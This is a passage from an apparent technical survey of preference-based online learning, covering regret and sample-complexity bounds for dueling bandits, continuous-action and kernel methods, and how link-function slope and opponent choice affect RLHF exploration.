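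The bounds follow from the choice of Γ. The error in an estimated difference is at most about √d times the uncertainty. With Γ of order Δ/√d, the error in an unqueried round is therefore smaller than the gap, which means that the selected action must be a best one. Only queried rounds cause regret. Each query reduces the remaining uncertainty, so at most about d/Γ² rounds can exceed the threshold. Substituting Γ gives

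queries ≤ constant × d²/Δ².

Over n queried rounds, the errors add up to at most about √d·√(dn), which for n = d²/Δ² gives

regret ≤ constant × d²/Δ.

Both bounds omit logarithms and the minimum link slope, and hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Neither grows with T, which is consistent with the log T lower bound because that bound is on expected regret. With probability δ, the learner may choose wrongly in all T rounds, so a bound on expected regret needs δ to be about 1/T, which makes log(1/δ) about log T.

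The next table compares the two algorithms for a linear reward with a uniform gap.

| | AURORA | APPO |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | K²d³/Δ | d²/Δ |
| Queries | K³d⁵/Δ² | d²/Δ² |
| States | any sequence | independent draws from one distribution |
| Gap known in advance | no | yes |
| Actions that count towards regret | both | only the first |

The last row makes a large difference because APPO selects one action and chooses the other at random in every round. On the tides prompt, a random response has an average gap of 1.5, so regret that counts both actions would grow in proportion to T. Ji and colleagues justify counting only the selected action with the argument for weak regret, that a user takes the best response on offer. An obvious way to avoid the growth in T is to show the selected action with itself whenever APPO does not query. Random actions would then add regret only in queried rounds,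 and the added regret would be of order d²/Δ².

Ji and colleagues also tested a practical variant, ADPO, on a language model with seven billion parameters. ADPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. ADPO uses a label only if the model's estimate of the reward difference is small, and otherwise trains on the label the model predicts. ADPO averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks with 32,000 labels, while DPO averaged 58.66 with 62,000.

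These scores are weak evidence that choosing the right pairs saves labels. DPO had already reached 58.60 after about 36,000 labels, so the remaining labels hardly mattered. When ADPO skipped the pairs it was confident about instead of training on its own predictions for them, it scored no higher than 58.50 with at least 38,000 labels, so its advantage seems to come from the predicted labels. The gain was concentrated on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, and ADPO did worse than DPO on three of the other five. The theory does not cover ADPO, which has neither a linear reward nor a threshold based on a known gap.

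Sekhari and colleagues extend active queries to decisions with H steps by running one copy of AURORA for each step. An expert compares actions by the total reward that would follow if the expert made all later choices. The bounds grow by a factor of H. The learner can outperform the expert because it learns to take the action the expert rates highest, even where the expert would act differently. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) reports a near-optimal trade-off between regret and queries in reinforcement learning. Its algorithm draws reward models at random so that deciding whether to query remains computationally feasible.

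### Identifying the best action

When the learner only has to name the best action, the relevant measure is sample complexity, and two nearly equal actions are a much bigger problem for sample complexity than for regret. If their rewards differ by 0.004, a learner that stays undecided between them for a million rounds accumulates regret of 2,000, or 0.002 per round, but telling them apart with an error probability of one in a million takes 6.9 million comparisons.

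Sometimes the learner can avoid a difficult comparison. Suppose that action X beats Y 51% of the time and Z 60% of the time, and that Z beats Y 80% of the time. X is the Condorcet winner, and the actions have the consistent order X, Z, Y. By Hoeffding's inequality, showing that Y loses to X takes about 23,000 comparisons at an error probability of 1%. Showing that Y loses to Z takes 26, and showing that Z loses to X takes 230. After these 256 comparisons, the learner knows that Y and Z each lose to another action, so X must be the Condorcet winner if one exists.

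The learner has still not established that X beats Y. It assumes that a winner exists. If Y beat X 51% of the time, the three actions would form a cycle and the learner would still return X. The learner also can't use this shortcut when the actions have rewards, because X would then have to beat Y at least as often as Z does.

Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, work out how much such comparisons can save in general. A 2024 algorithm by Maiti and colleagues has a guarantee that uses only the winner's own preference gaps. It requires about log(1/δ)·Σ 1/ε_i² comparisons, where δ is the permitted error probability. This is the best possible order when the winner is the strongest opponent of every loser, as it is under strong stochastic transitivity. In other problems a loser's strongest opponent may be some other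 action, and the learner has to find it first. A 2016 method by Karnin does this. As δ shrinks, the main term in the bound on its expected number of comparisons depends on each loser's strongest opponent, but another term grows at least like K². For a fixed δ and many actions, the number of comparisons that Saad and colleagues' algorithm needs is of order

min{ Σ 1/ε_i², Σ K/S_i },

apart from logarithms. Both sums run over all losers, and S_i adds up the squares of the amounts by which action i's winning probability falls short of one half, over all opponents that beat it.

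The factor K/S_i reflects the search for a strong opponent. Suppose that one of 100 actions beats the winner in 49% of comparisons but loses 80% of its comparisons with a single other action. Ignoring constants, the learner needs about 1/0.01² = 10,000 comparisons to show that the action loses to the winner, but only about 100/0.3², or 1,100, to find the strong opponent. If ten actions beat the action that clearly, the learner finds one of them about ten times sooner. When δ is smaller, the learner needs more comparisons to confirm each loss, so it is worth searching longer for the strongest opponent.

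The algorithm does not take any of these quantities as input. In each round it searches for a strong opponent for each remaining action, and that opponent can be an action it has already eliminated. It scores each remaining action by its result against that opponent and by one of its poorer results against the other remaining actions, then eliminates the lowest-scoring eighth. Scoring against the remaining actions protects a winner that is nearly tied with one rival but clearly beats most others. If the evidence is too weak at the end, the algorithm starts again with twice as many comparisons.

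Saad and colleagues also prove that the search is unavoidable. They rearrange a problem's preference gaps so that a learner cannot guess where the strong opponents are, and show that every reliable algorithm then needs as many comparisons as their bound gives, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with 64 actions, their method needed fewer comparisons than Maiti and colleagues' algorithm. Karnin's method could be competitive at that size, but the number of comparisons it needed grew much faster as the number of actions rose towards 900.

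## What replaces the gap when there are infinitely many actions?

Suppose a company can set the sugar content of a lemonade anywhere between 0 and 1, and people like 0.4 best. If the reward is continuous, 0.41 is slightly worse, 0.401 is worse by even less, and no setting is second best. The reward gaps come arbitrarily close to zero, so a regret bound of log T divided by the smallest gap is infinite.

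When there are infinitely many actions, smoothness of the reward across actions has to replace the gap. If one action had a reward of 1 and all others had 0, a learner would almost certainly never try the right one. Continuity alone wouldn't help, because the reward could rise to 1 and fall back within a very narrow interval. A Lipschitz condition limits how narrow a peak can be. It also lets the learner use a comparison of two actions to learn about nearby ones, just as smoothness over states let it use information from one prompt on similar prompts.

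The simplest method is a grid. Let the actions fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and let the reward have a slope of at most 1. A grid with spacing h has about h^(−d) actions, and its best action loses at most about h compared with the true best. Since K unrelated actions cause a worst-case regret of order √(KT), the total is of order

√(h^(−d)·T) + hT.

The two terms balance at h = T^(−1/(d+2)), where both are T^((d+1)/(d+2)). This is T^(2/3) in one dimension and T^(11/12) in ten dimensions, so regret in ten dimensions is almost proportional to T.

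### How many actions are nearly the best

A grid is equally fine everywhere, but only the region around the best action needs a fine one. In 2008, Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal introduced an alternative called zooming for learners that observe numerical rewards. A zooming learner first tests large regions, then discards the poor ones and divides the rest into smaller regions.

The regret of such a learner depends on how many actions are nearly as good as the best. Collect all actions with a gap of at most ε and count the balls of radius ε needed to cover them. If about ε^(−z) balls are enough for every ε, then z is the zooming dimension. Rewards within one ball differ by about ε, so the learner can treat the ball as a single action with a gap of about ε. Ruling it out takes about log T/ε² comparisons that cost about ε each, which adds log T/ε to the regret. Apart from the logarithm, all the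 balls together add ε^(−(z+1)). If the learner stops refining at this scale, it loses about ε in each remaining round, so

regret ≈ ε^(−(z+1)) + εT.

The balance is at ε = T^(−1/(z+2)), and regret is of order T^((z+1)/(z+2)). With finitely many actions, regret can grow as slowly as log T, because only the best action is left once ε is below the smallest gap, and refinement can end there.

The zooming dimension measures how quickly the reward falls away from its peak. Suppose the loss at distance |x − x*| from the best action x* is |x − x*|^p. The actions with a gap of at most ε then form a ball of radius ε^(1/p), whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/p). A ball of radius ε has a volume proportional to ε^d. Dividing the first volume by the second gives about ε^(−(d−d/p)) balls, so

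z = d(1 − 1/p).

| Shape of the peak | z, d = 1 | Regret | For a million rounds | z, d = 10 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, p = 1 | 0 | T^0.5 | 1,000 | 0 | T^0.5 |
| Quadratic, p = 2 | 1/2 | T^0.6 | 4,000 | 5 | T^0.857 |
| Cubic, p = 3 | 2/3 | T^0.625 | 5,600 | 6.7 | T^0.885 |
| Flat plateau | 1 | T^0.667 | 10,000 | 10 | T^0.917 |

A sharp peak helps in the same way as a large gap, because actions a short distance from the best one are clearly worse. On a plateau, the zooming dimension equals d, and the rate is no better than the grid's. The zooming dimension overstates the difficulty in this case, because a learner that has found the plateau incurs no regret anywhere on it.

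If the share of actions with a gap of at most ε is of order ε^b, then z = d − b for any Lipschitz reward. The exponent b closely parallels the exponent in the margin condition. A larger b means fewer near-best actions, just as a larger margin exponent means fewer states with a small gap between actions. Smoothness limits b. With a slope of at most 1, every action within ε of x* has a gap of at most ε, so b cannot exceed d and z cannot be negative. This argument therefore never gives a rate better than √T for a Lipschitz reward on a continuous set.

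### Comparing every region with one reference action

*Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) extends zooming to learners that see only comparisons. This is difficult because a region's win rate depends on its opponent. Suppose actions in region A have a reward of 0.6 and face an opponent with a reward of 0.9, while actions in region B have a reward of 0.4 and face an opponent with a reward of 0.1. Under the logistic link, A wins 43% of its comparisons and B wins 57%, so a learner that kept the region with the higher win rate would discard the better one. If both regions instead face an opponent with a reward of 0.5, A wins 52.5% and B wins 47.5%, so their win rates rank them correctly.

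Their algorithm, ARC-DUELLI, therefore uses one reference action for a whole round. It starts each round with the action set as a single cube and works through smaller and smaller cubes. At depth h the cubes have side length r = 2^(−h+1), and each splits into 2^d cubes at the next depth. For each cube, the algorithm draws 16·log(T/δ)/r² actions at random, where δ sets the permitted probability of failure, and compares each of them with the reference. The cube's score is its win rate minus one half.

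The algorithm has a benchmark, which is the score against the reference of the cube that the reference came from. Let Γ be the largest slope of the link function, ¼ for the logistic link. A cube is out if its score falls short of the benchmark by more than

2r(1 + Γ).

Otherwise, the algorithm splits it and scores the smaller cubes. Round m stops at depth m. The algorithm then takes the next reference from the highest-scoring cube at that depth and uses further comparisons within that cube to set the next benchmark. After the last round, it shows the final reference with itself until the horizon T.

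The threshold is just large enough to avoid eliminating the best action. Against any reference, the best action wins at least as often as any action in the benchmark cube, so its cube can score below the benchmark only because of errors in the two scores. With high probability, sampling noise shifts each score by at most r. Averaging over a cube shifts it by at most Γr, because rewards within the cube differ by at most r and the link multiplies this difference by at most Γ. The total error in each score is then at most (1 + Γ)r, and the threshold is twice this because the comparison involves two scores.

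Showing that the surviving cubes are nearly optimal requires the opposite inequality. A small difference in scores must imply a small difference in rewards, which fails where the link function is flat. Sharma and colleagues therefore assume a bi-Lipschitz link, one whose slope always lies between a positive minimum κ and a maximum Γ. Writing q = Γ/κ, they prove that every action in a surviving cube has a preference gap of at most

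2q(2q + 4)(1 + Γ)·r.

Rewards in this setting differ by at most 1, so q is 1.27 for the logistic link and the bound is about 21r. If rewards could differ by up to 5, the factor q(2q + 4) would be about 360 times larger.

Using this bound in the zooming calculation, Sharma and colleagues obtain regret of order T^((z+1)/(z+2)), apart from logarithms. They measure regret in preference gaps and count both actions in each comparison. Restarting from the largest cube in every round adds only a constant factor, because the smallest cubes use most of the comparisons. It also lets the algorithm store only the current cube, the reference and a few counts, which take about d·log T bits.

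The algorithm needs to know both z and Γ. It uses z to choose the number of rounds. If its value for Γ is too low, it may discard the best action, and if the value is too high, it keeps poor cubes longer than necessary.

With a sharp peak, the exponent no longer depends on the dimension, but the constant still does. With the logistic link and rewards that differ by at most 1, scores against the same reference differ by at most ¼, apart from noise. The threshold for dropping a cube is 0.31 at depth 4 and 0.16 at depth 5, so no cube can be dropped before depth 5. By then there are 16^d cubes, or about a trillion in ten dimensions.

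### The lower bound and the experiments

To show that the rate is the best possible, Sharma and colleagues turn any dueling algorithm into an algorithm for numerical rewards. Suppose that each action x pays 1 with probability μ(x) and 0 otherwise. Whenever the dueling algorithm asks for a comparison, the new algorithm tries both actions once and declares the one that paid more the winner, with a coin flip for ties. Then

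P(x beats y) = μ(x)(1 − μ(y)) + ½[μ(x)μ(y) + (1 − μ(x))(1 − μ(y))] = ½(1 + μ(x) − μ(y)).

This is exactly a comparison under a linear link, so the dueling algorithm works as intended. The new algorithm makes 2T choices, and its regret in reward is twice the dueling regret in preference gaps. A dueling algorithm that beat T^((z+1)/(z+2)) would therefore give an algorithm for numerical rewards that beats the known lower bound.

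Sharma and colleagues prove this rate only for the linear link. It probably also holds for the logistic link, because the hard problems involve small reward differences, where the logistic curve is almost straight.

In their main experiment, the actions were points in a square, the reward had one sharp peak, and labels followed the logistic link. They ran ARC-DUELLI 50 times for 100 million comparisons each, starting every run from a reference far from the peak. The reference moved close to the best action in every run. ARC-DUELLI's cumulative regret was well below that of Yue and colleagues' Interleaved Filter algorithm run on a uniform grid.

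Sharma and colleagues credit adaptive zooming for this advantage, but the constants in their algorithm make that doubtful. In this problem, even the worst action in the square has a preference gap of only about 0.15, which is below the threshold at depth 5, so the algorithm cannot eliminate any cube before depth 6. Depth 6 has 1,024 cubes, and scoring them all takes more than 300 million comparisons, three times the budget. Run as published, the algorithm would complete five rounds without eliminating anything, so its lower regret would have to come from something else.

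Sharma and colleagues also tested six other rewards on the square, with zooming dimensions from 0 for a sharp peak to 2 for a plateau. One had its best actions on a ring, which gives z = 1 because a ring is one-dimensional. The reference approached the best region in each case, and the same happened with five link functions. These tests support the claim that the algorithm finds good actions. However, Sharma and colleagues don't report how fast regret grows with T for different values of z, which would be needed to test the rate.

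### Concave rewards and gradients

A zooming learner uses smoothness only to generalise within a small region. Stronger assumptions about the shape of the reward let a learner draw conclusions about distant actions. If the reward is concave, or equivalently the cost is convex, every local maximum is a global maximum, so the learner only needs to know which direction increases the reward.

Comparisons provide this information. Suppose the learner compares its current action x with x + δu, where u is a random direction of length 1 and δ is a small step. For the logistic link, the new action wins with probability of about

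½ + ¼·δ·(u · ∇r*(x)),

where ∇r* is the gradient, the direction of steepest ascent. Multiply u by 1 if the new action wins and by 0 if it loses, then subtract u/2. Averaged over random directions, the result points along the gradient. All comparisons are between neighbours, so scores from distant regions never have to be comparable.

Dividing by δ to recover the gradient gives an estimate with noise of order 1/δ. For a merely concave reward, gradient ascent with such noise adds regret of order √T/δ, and the steps themselves add about δ per round. The two terms balance at δ = T^(−1/4), which gives regret of order T^(3/4). According to Sharma and colleagues, Yue and Joachims proved this rate in 2009 with the first algorithm of this kind.

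Kumagai improved the rate to √(T·log T) in 2017 for cost functions that are smooth and strongly convex, so the reward near its peak lies between two quadratic curves. A similar calculation explains the improvement. Strong concavity of the reward reduces the regret from noisy gradients to about log T/δ². Smoothness reduces the average regret from a step to about δ², because steps uphill and downhill nearly cancel. The total regret, about log T/δ² + δ²T, is smallest when δ⁴ = log T/T, where it is of order √(T·log T). Saha, Koren and Mansour extended this line of work to all smooth convex cost functions in 2021 and to more general link functions in 2025.

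Such a reward has a quadratic peak, so its zooming dimension is d/2, and zooming gives only T^0.6 regret in one dimension. A learner that knows the reward's shape can get √T by comparing actions that are farther apart. Let the reward be −(x − x*)² and let the learner's guess be off by e. A zooming learner would compare actions whose rewards differ by about e². The learner that knows the shape can compare the two actions at distance δ on either side of its guess, whose rewards differ by 4eδ. If δ is much larger than e, detecting this difference takes about 1/(eδ)² comparisons, and each adds about δ² to the regret. These comparisons therefore add about 1/e² in total, whatever δ is. If the learner stops at this accuracy, it loses about e² per round, so its regret is about 1/e² + e²T, and choosing e to minimize this gives √T.

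Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, study how well this approach tolerates human error. They assume a strongly concave reward and people whose perception of reward differences improves with experience. In round t the error can be arbitrary but has a size of at most about t^(ρ−1), so the errors add up to about T^ρ. Their algorithm builds on Kumagai's, and its regret is of order

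d · max{√T, T^ρ},

apart from logarithms. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, again by converting a problem with numerical rewards through a linear link. Errors that add up to no more than √T therefore do not change the rate. With ρ = 0.75 and a million rounds, the second term is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for the first. Knowing that the errors shrink over time, and how fast, does not lower the bound.

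With ten dimensions and a million rounds, d√T is 10,000, while the zooming rate for a quadratic peak is about 139,000, ignoring constants. But concavity is a strong assumption. A listener who likes both folk and metal but dislikes everything in between does not have a concave reward, and gradient ascent could stop at the lower peak. For rewards that are concave but not strongly concave, Cheng and colleagues give T^(3/4) as the best known upper bound.

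### Kernels and neural networks

Kernel methods allow the reward to have several peaks and still benefit from smoothness beyond the Lipschitz condition. A kernel measures how similar two actions are and defines a class of rewards, each a weighted sum of possibly infinitely many features. The learner knows the kernel and a limit on the overall size of the weights.

Kayal and colleagues prove that with infinitely many actions, regret is of order √(I(T)·T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here I(T) is the maximum information gain, which is the most a learner can find out about the reward from T comparisons. It stays small for a simple class of reward functions because later comparisons add little to what the learner already knows. For a linear reward in d dimensions, I(T) is about d·log T, so regret is of order √(dT), again ignoring logarithmic factors.

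A common choice is the Matérn kernel, which has a smoothness parameter ν that plays roughly the role of β. Its information gain is of order T^(d/(2ν+d)), and substituting this gives

regret ≈ √(T^(d/(2ν+d)) · T) = T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)).

For ν = 1, the exponent is (d+1)/(d+2), the same as for a grid with a Lipschitz reward. For ν = 2.5, the exponent is 0.583 in one dimension and 0.833 in ten. As ν grows, the exponent approaches one half. Finding an action with a preference gap of at most ε takes about ε^(−(2+d/ν)) comparisons. With ν = 2.5 and d = 10, halving ε requires 64 times as many comparisons.

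More smoothness also makes the peak flatter. A differentiable reward has zero slope at a peak in the interior of the action set, so if its second derivatives are bounded, it cannot fall faster than quadratically near the peak. The zooming dimension is then at least d/2. Smoothness creates more near-best actions, as it created close calls between states, but it also lets the learner estimate all of them together. The kernel bound reflects only the second effect and is the same for every peak in the class.

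Kayal and colleagues' algorithm works in batches. Within a batch, it compares the two remaining actions whose reward difference is most uncertain. At the end of each batch, it discards every action that some other action clearly beats. A million rounds take five batches, the first with 1,000 comparisons and the second with about 32,000. The uncertainty depends only on which pairs the learner has compared, so the choice of pairs in a batch does not depend on that batch's labels. This independence narrows the confidence intervals by a factor of √I(T).

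An earlier bound by Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024) was of order I(T)·√T, with a further factor for the slope of the link. For the Matérn kernel, this bound exceeds T whenever d is larger than 2ν, so with ν = 2.5 it guarantees nothing above five dimensions. Kayal and colleagues compared their algorithm with the earlier one on synthetic functions and on preferences among 275 restaurants, each described by 32 numbers computed from the text of its reviews. The new algorithm had lower average regret in all tests.

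The number of comparisons matches a lower bound by Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017) for learners that see numerical rewards. Kayal and colleagues present this match as an informal argument. The lower bound assumes Gaussian noise, whereas the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to a different noise distribution.

Engineers usually estimate rewards with neural networks. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that trains a network on all the comparisons so far. The learner picks the action with the highest estimated reward, then adds a bonus for uncertainty to each action's estimate and picks the action with the highest total for comparison. The number of actions in each round is finite, but the state can change from round to round.

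The proof relies on extremely wide networks, which behave almost like linear functions of a fixed set of features during training. The effective dimension D measures how many of these features matter for the data, much as the information gain does. The main term of the regret bound is D√T/κ, where κ is the minimum link slope. The bound grows more slowly than T only if D grows more slowly than √T, which Verma and colleagues assume. Kayal and colleagues warn that the information gain of the kernels that describe wide networks can grow faster than √T, in which case the neural bound would guarantee nothing.

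### Continuous actions with states

Saha and Schapire (2025), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, study problems with continuous actions and states that change from round to round. They report regret of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors, and describe it as the first such guarantee for general problems of this type. Another version of the paper, *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for General Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression*, also gives K√T regret for K actions.

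Saha and Schapire's method does not require a reward to exist, so it also covers preference cycles, in which every action loses to some other. They therefore measure best-response regret, which compares the learner's choices in each round with the action that does best against them. In a cycle, the learner can keep this regret low only by choosing at random. When a reward exists, the action that does best against the learner's choices is always the best action, so best-response regret equals the usual regret in preference units, up to a constant.

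The algorithm also needs only an offline oracle, a procedure that fits a model of preferences to a fixed dataset. Earlier methods typically needed an online oracle, which has to predict well in every round as data arrive. Saha and Schapire point out that online oracles are computationally infeasible for complex function classes.

A rate of √(dT) cannot hold for every Lipschitz reward, because in the special case of a problem with one state, Sharma and colleagues' lower bound grows faster than √T whenever z is above zero. The rate must therefore require more structure than the Lipschitz condition, and Saha and Schapire's slides limit it to "special classes".

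The table below omits logarithms. Its third column gives the power of T in ten dimensions.

| Assumption | Regret | Power of T, d = 10 | Matching lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz reward with zooming dimension z (Sharma and colleagues) | T^((z+1)/(z+2)) | 0.5 for a sharp peak, 0.857 for a quadratic one, 0.917 for a plateau | yes, for the linear link |
| Concave reward (Yue and Joachims) | T^(3/4) | 0.75 | no, the lower bound is √T |
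| Smooth and strongly concave reward (Kumagai; Cheng and colleagues) | d√T | 0.5 | yes, for the linear link |
| Matérn kernel with smoothness ν (Kayal and colleagues) | T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) | 0.833 for ν = 2.5 | informal, from numerical rewards |
| Wide neural network with effective dimension D, finitely many actions (Verma and colleagues) | D√T/κ | 0.5 plus the growth of D | none given |
| Special classes with states and continuous actions (Saha and Schapire) | √(dT) | 0.5 | described as near-optimal |

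## Why can a large reward difference slow learning down?

When the reward difference between two actions is large, it is easy to learn which is better but hard to learn by how much. In the tides example, response A beats response D in 99.3% of comparisons, so a few labels are enough to show which is better. But A would also win almost every time if D were even worse, so the labels provide little information about how much better A is.

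Both sample sizes follow from earlier formulas. For a preference gap ε, setting the error bound exp(−2nε²) to 5% gives

n = log 20 / (2ε²) ≈ 1.5/ε².

To estimate the size of the difference, the learner takes the log-odds of the observed win rate. If the true winning probability is p, the win rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by the slope of the link function converts this into an error in reward. The slope of the logistic function is also p(1 − p), so

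standard error of the reward difference ≈ 1/√(n × slope).

A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 100/slope comparisons.

| Reward difference | Probability that the better action wins | Comparisons to settle the order | Comparisons to estimate the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 2,400 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 28 | 510 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 6 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 6 | 2.2 million |

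When the reward difference is large, nearly all the information about its size comes from upsets, the comparisons that the worse action wins. At a difference of 5, upsets happen about once in 150 comparisons, so 15,000 comparisons contain about 100. That number typically varies by about 10, which changes the estimated odds by 10% and the log-odds by 0.1.

A learner needs to know the size of a reward difference when it compares two good actions through a poor one, but not when it only has to pick the better of two actions it compares directly. Suppose labellers compare A with D and B with D, but never A with B. The estimated lead of A over B is the difference between two large and noisy estimates. Reaching a given precision takes about 140 times as many comparisons as a direct test of A against B. With C as the common opponent, the factor is only about 5. The star graph from the offline analysis,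 in which every action is compared with the same reference action, can therefore perform much worse than we would expect from its λ₂ if the reference is a poor action.

Intermediate actions can also reduce the number of comparisons needed to measure a large difference. If three actions divide a difference of 10 into four steps of 2.5, the learner can estimate each step and add the estimates, which takes about 23,000 comparisons in total instead of 2.2 million. The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the difference if the learner compares the two actions directly, but only in proportion to the square of the difference if there are enough intermediate actions.

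### How the slope enters the bounds

A worst-case bound has to hold for the largest reward difference that can occur, where the link function is flattest. For the logistic link, the minimum slope κ is close to e^(−R) when rewards span a large range R. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for linear rewards contains the factor 1/κ, so the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows like 1/κ². The factor 1/κ² is about 23,000 for a range of 5 and 485 million for a range of 10.

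The log-odds calculation suggests a milder dependence, because its standard error contains 1/√slope rather than 1/slope. Labels are less noisy where the link is flat, because their outcome is nearly certain. Zhu and colleagues' proof does not use this fact and applies the same noise bound to every label. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the smaller factor 1/√κ, which reduces the required number of comparisons to order 1/κ.

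Variance-aware bounds go further by using the noise of each comparison actually made instead of the worst case. With the logistic link, the variance of a label equals the slope. Suppose the learner weights each past comparison by its slope when it calculates how uncertain a reward difference is. For a linear reward with d features, the standard argument then bounds the errors over T rounds, apart from logarithms and lower-order terms, by

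d · √(sum over t of 1/slope_t) in reward units,

d · √(sum over t of slope_t) in preference units.

The second expression replaces the number of rounds with the total variance of the labels. Comparisons with a nearly certain outcome add almost nothing to this variance, but they dominate the first expression. Suppose that 1% of rounds compare actions whose rewards differ by 10 and the rest compare actions whose rewards differ by 1. The bound in reward units is then about 15·d√T. It would be about 148·d√T if the rewards differed by 10 in every round, and about 2.3·d√T if they differed by 1 in every round.

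Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that weighting by the curvature of the likelihood removes the slope factor from the confidence set, but that the factor still appears in the regret bound that Das and co-authors derived with this weighting in 2024. Schlaginhaufen's group leaves the weights out of its own algorithm because the unweighted version takes less computation to update.

Summaries of regret bounds often omit the slope of the logistic function. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the regret of its optimistic learner as of order √T, but the bound in its theorem also contains the factor 1/γ. Here γ = 1/(2 + e^(−B) + e^B) is the slope at B, the largest permitted length of the weight vector. For B = 5, this factor is about 150. Strictly, the slope at 2B should apply, because two feature vectors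 of length 1 can differ by 2 and their rewards by 2B. That would raise the factor to about 22,000.

The next table shows where the factor appears in bounds from this and earlier sections.

| Result | Inverse slope |
|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, linear reward | written out as 1/κ |
| Verma and colleagues, neural dueling bandits | written out as 1/κ |
| Bai and colleagues | in the theorem, but not in the summary |
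| Luo and colleagues, neural reward | in the constant |
| Chen and Tan, RL-LOW | in the constant that multiplies H in the exponent |
| Sharma and colleagues, ARC-DUELLI | in the constant, through the ratio of largest to smallest slope |
| Ji and colleagues, APPO | in the full bounds, but not in the short form d²/Δ |
| Yue, Zoghi, Komiyama and their colleagues | none, because they measure regret in preference gaps |

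### Choosing a better opponent

An online learner can avoid the flat part of the link function by choosing its comparisons well. But several methods for online RLHF draw one response from the current model and the other from the starting model. As the current model improves, it comes to win nearly every comparison, so the labels provide less and less information about how to improve it.

Xie and co-authors introduced XPO, an exploration method of this kind, in 2024. It adds to the training objective a bonus for responses whose reward might be high. The bound in its guarantee grows exponentially with the reward range, and the paper left open whether an efficient method could avoid this.

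*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows with an example that the exponential factor reflects slow learning, not just a weakness of the proof. A poor action has reward 0, and two good actions have rewards R and R − 2. The starting policy almost always picks the poor action. For R = 10, the best action beats the poor one 99.995% of the time, and the second-best beats it 99.97% of the time. In 1,000 comparisons with each, the poor action would most likely never win, so the learner would have no evidence about which good action is better. Comparing the two good actions directly would show which is better in about ten rounds.

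Li and Yan prove that if the starting policy picks each good action with probability 1/m, then with probability at least 1/64 the learner loses at least 0.01 per round for about min{m, e^R/2} rounds. The result depends on m because a starting policy that sometimes picks a good action gives the learner a useful opponent for comparison.

Exponential factors can also arise when the link is steep. VPO, a related method, draws both responses from the current policy. In Li and Yan's example for VPO, the best of three actions has a reward only 1 above the others, so the link is steep. If the first comparison doesn't include the best action, the bonus favours the other two, because their rewards relative to the best action remain uncertain. Comparing those two with each other doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the policy almost never tries the best action. The time until it does can grow exponentially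 with the permitted reward range divided by the weight of the penalty for leaving the starting model.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, remove the exponential dependence on the reward range by periodically replacing the policy that the learner is compared with. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, compares responses from the current policy with those from a fixed opponent for an interval, then makes the policy it has learned the next opponent. Its exploration bonus favours policies that might beat the opponent often, rather than policies that might have a high reward.

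A good opponent makes it safe to convert preferences into rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that if the chosen response leads the opponent's response by at most 1 in reward, then

reward lost ≤ 20R × [P(best beats opponent) − P(chosen beats opponent)].

The factor is not exponential because the learner never relies on a part of the logistic curve that is flat throughout. Suppose first that the best response leads the chosen one by at most 1. Both responses' leads over the opponent then lie between −1 and 2, where the curve's slope is at least 0.105, so the reward lost is at most about ten times the difference in winning probability. If the best response leads the chosen one by more than 1, their winning probabilities differ by at least 0.15, while the reward lost is at most R.

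If the starting model is a poor opponent, the best response beats it almost every time, and after enough rounds the learned policy wins nearly as often. A policy that wins at least 73% of comparisons against a given response has a reward at least 1 higher. Each new opponent therefore improves on the last by at least a constant amount until it is nearly optimal, so about R intervals are enough, and the learner never has to measure a large reward difference precisely.

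To come within ε of the best average reward, SE-POPO needs a number of comparisons of order

d·R⁷/ε²,

apart from logarithms and the complexity of the reward class. This is polynomial in R, but R⁷ is not small. If we ignore constants, it is below e^R only for ranges above about 21, and below e^(2R) only above about 6.6. The theorem also assumes that winning probabilities are linear in d features. A linear reward with a logistic link does not satisfy this condition, so d is not simply the number of reward features. An extension replaces d with a more general measure of complexity.

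An experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrates the effect of the opponent. They trained a language model with eight billion parameters by repeated rounds of DPO, using a reward model to supply the labels. In the first version, both responses came from the current model. In the second, one response came from the starting model. After two rounds, both versions beat the starting model about 87% of the time, but the average reward was −3.35 for the first and −4.09 for the second. The win rate against a weak opponent thus did not reflect the 0.74 difference in reward. After three rounds, the win rates were 91.2% for the first version and 89.4% for the second. The published table gives the second version the higher average reward at that point, which contradicts the text, so the two entries are probably swapped.

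The evidence for SE-POPO itself is weaker. On held-out prompts, it beat the comparison responses 73.3% of the time, against 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. The tested version drops part of the exploration bonus to save computation, and this omission encourages longer responses.

Li and Yan update the opponent in every round, by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, the regret for A actions is of order

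(A^(3/2)·R^(3/2) + A²·R)·√T,

apart from logarithms. An action far below the best is hard to measure exactly, but the policy also chooses it rarely, so the error does little harm. This guarantee bounds the loss during learning, while Chen and colleagues bound the loss of the final policy. However, it covers only problems with a single state.

### Comparing whole trajectories

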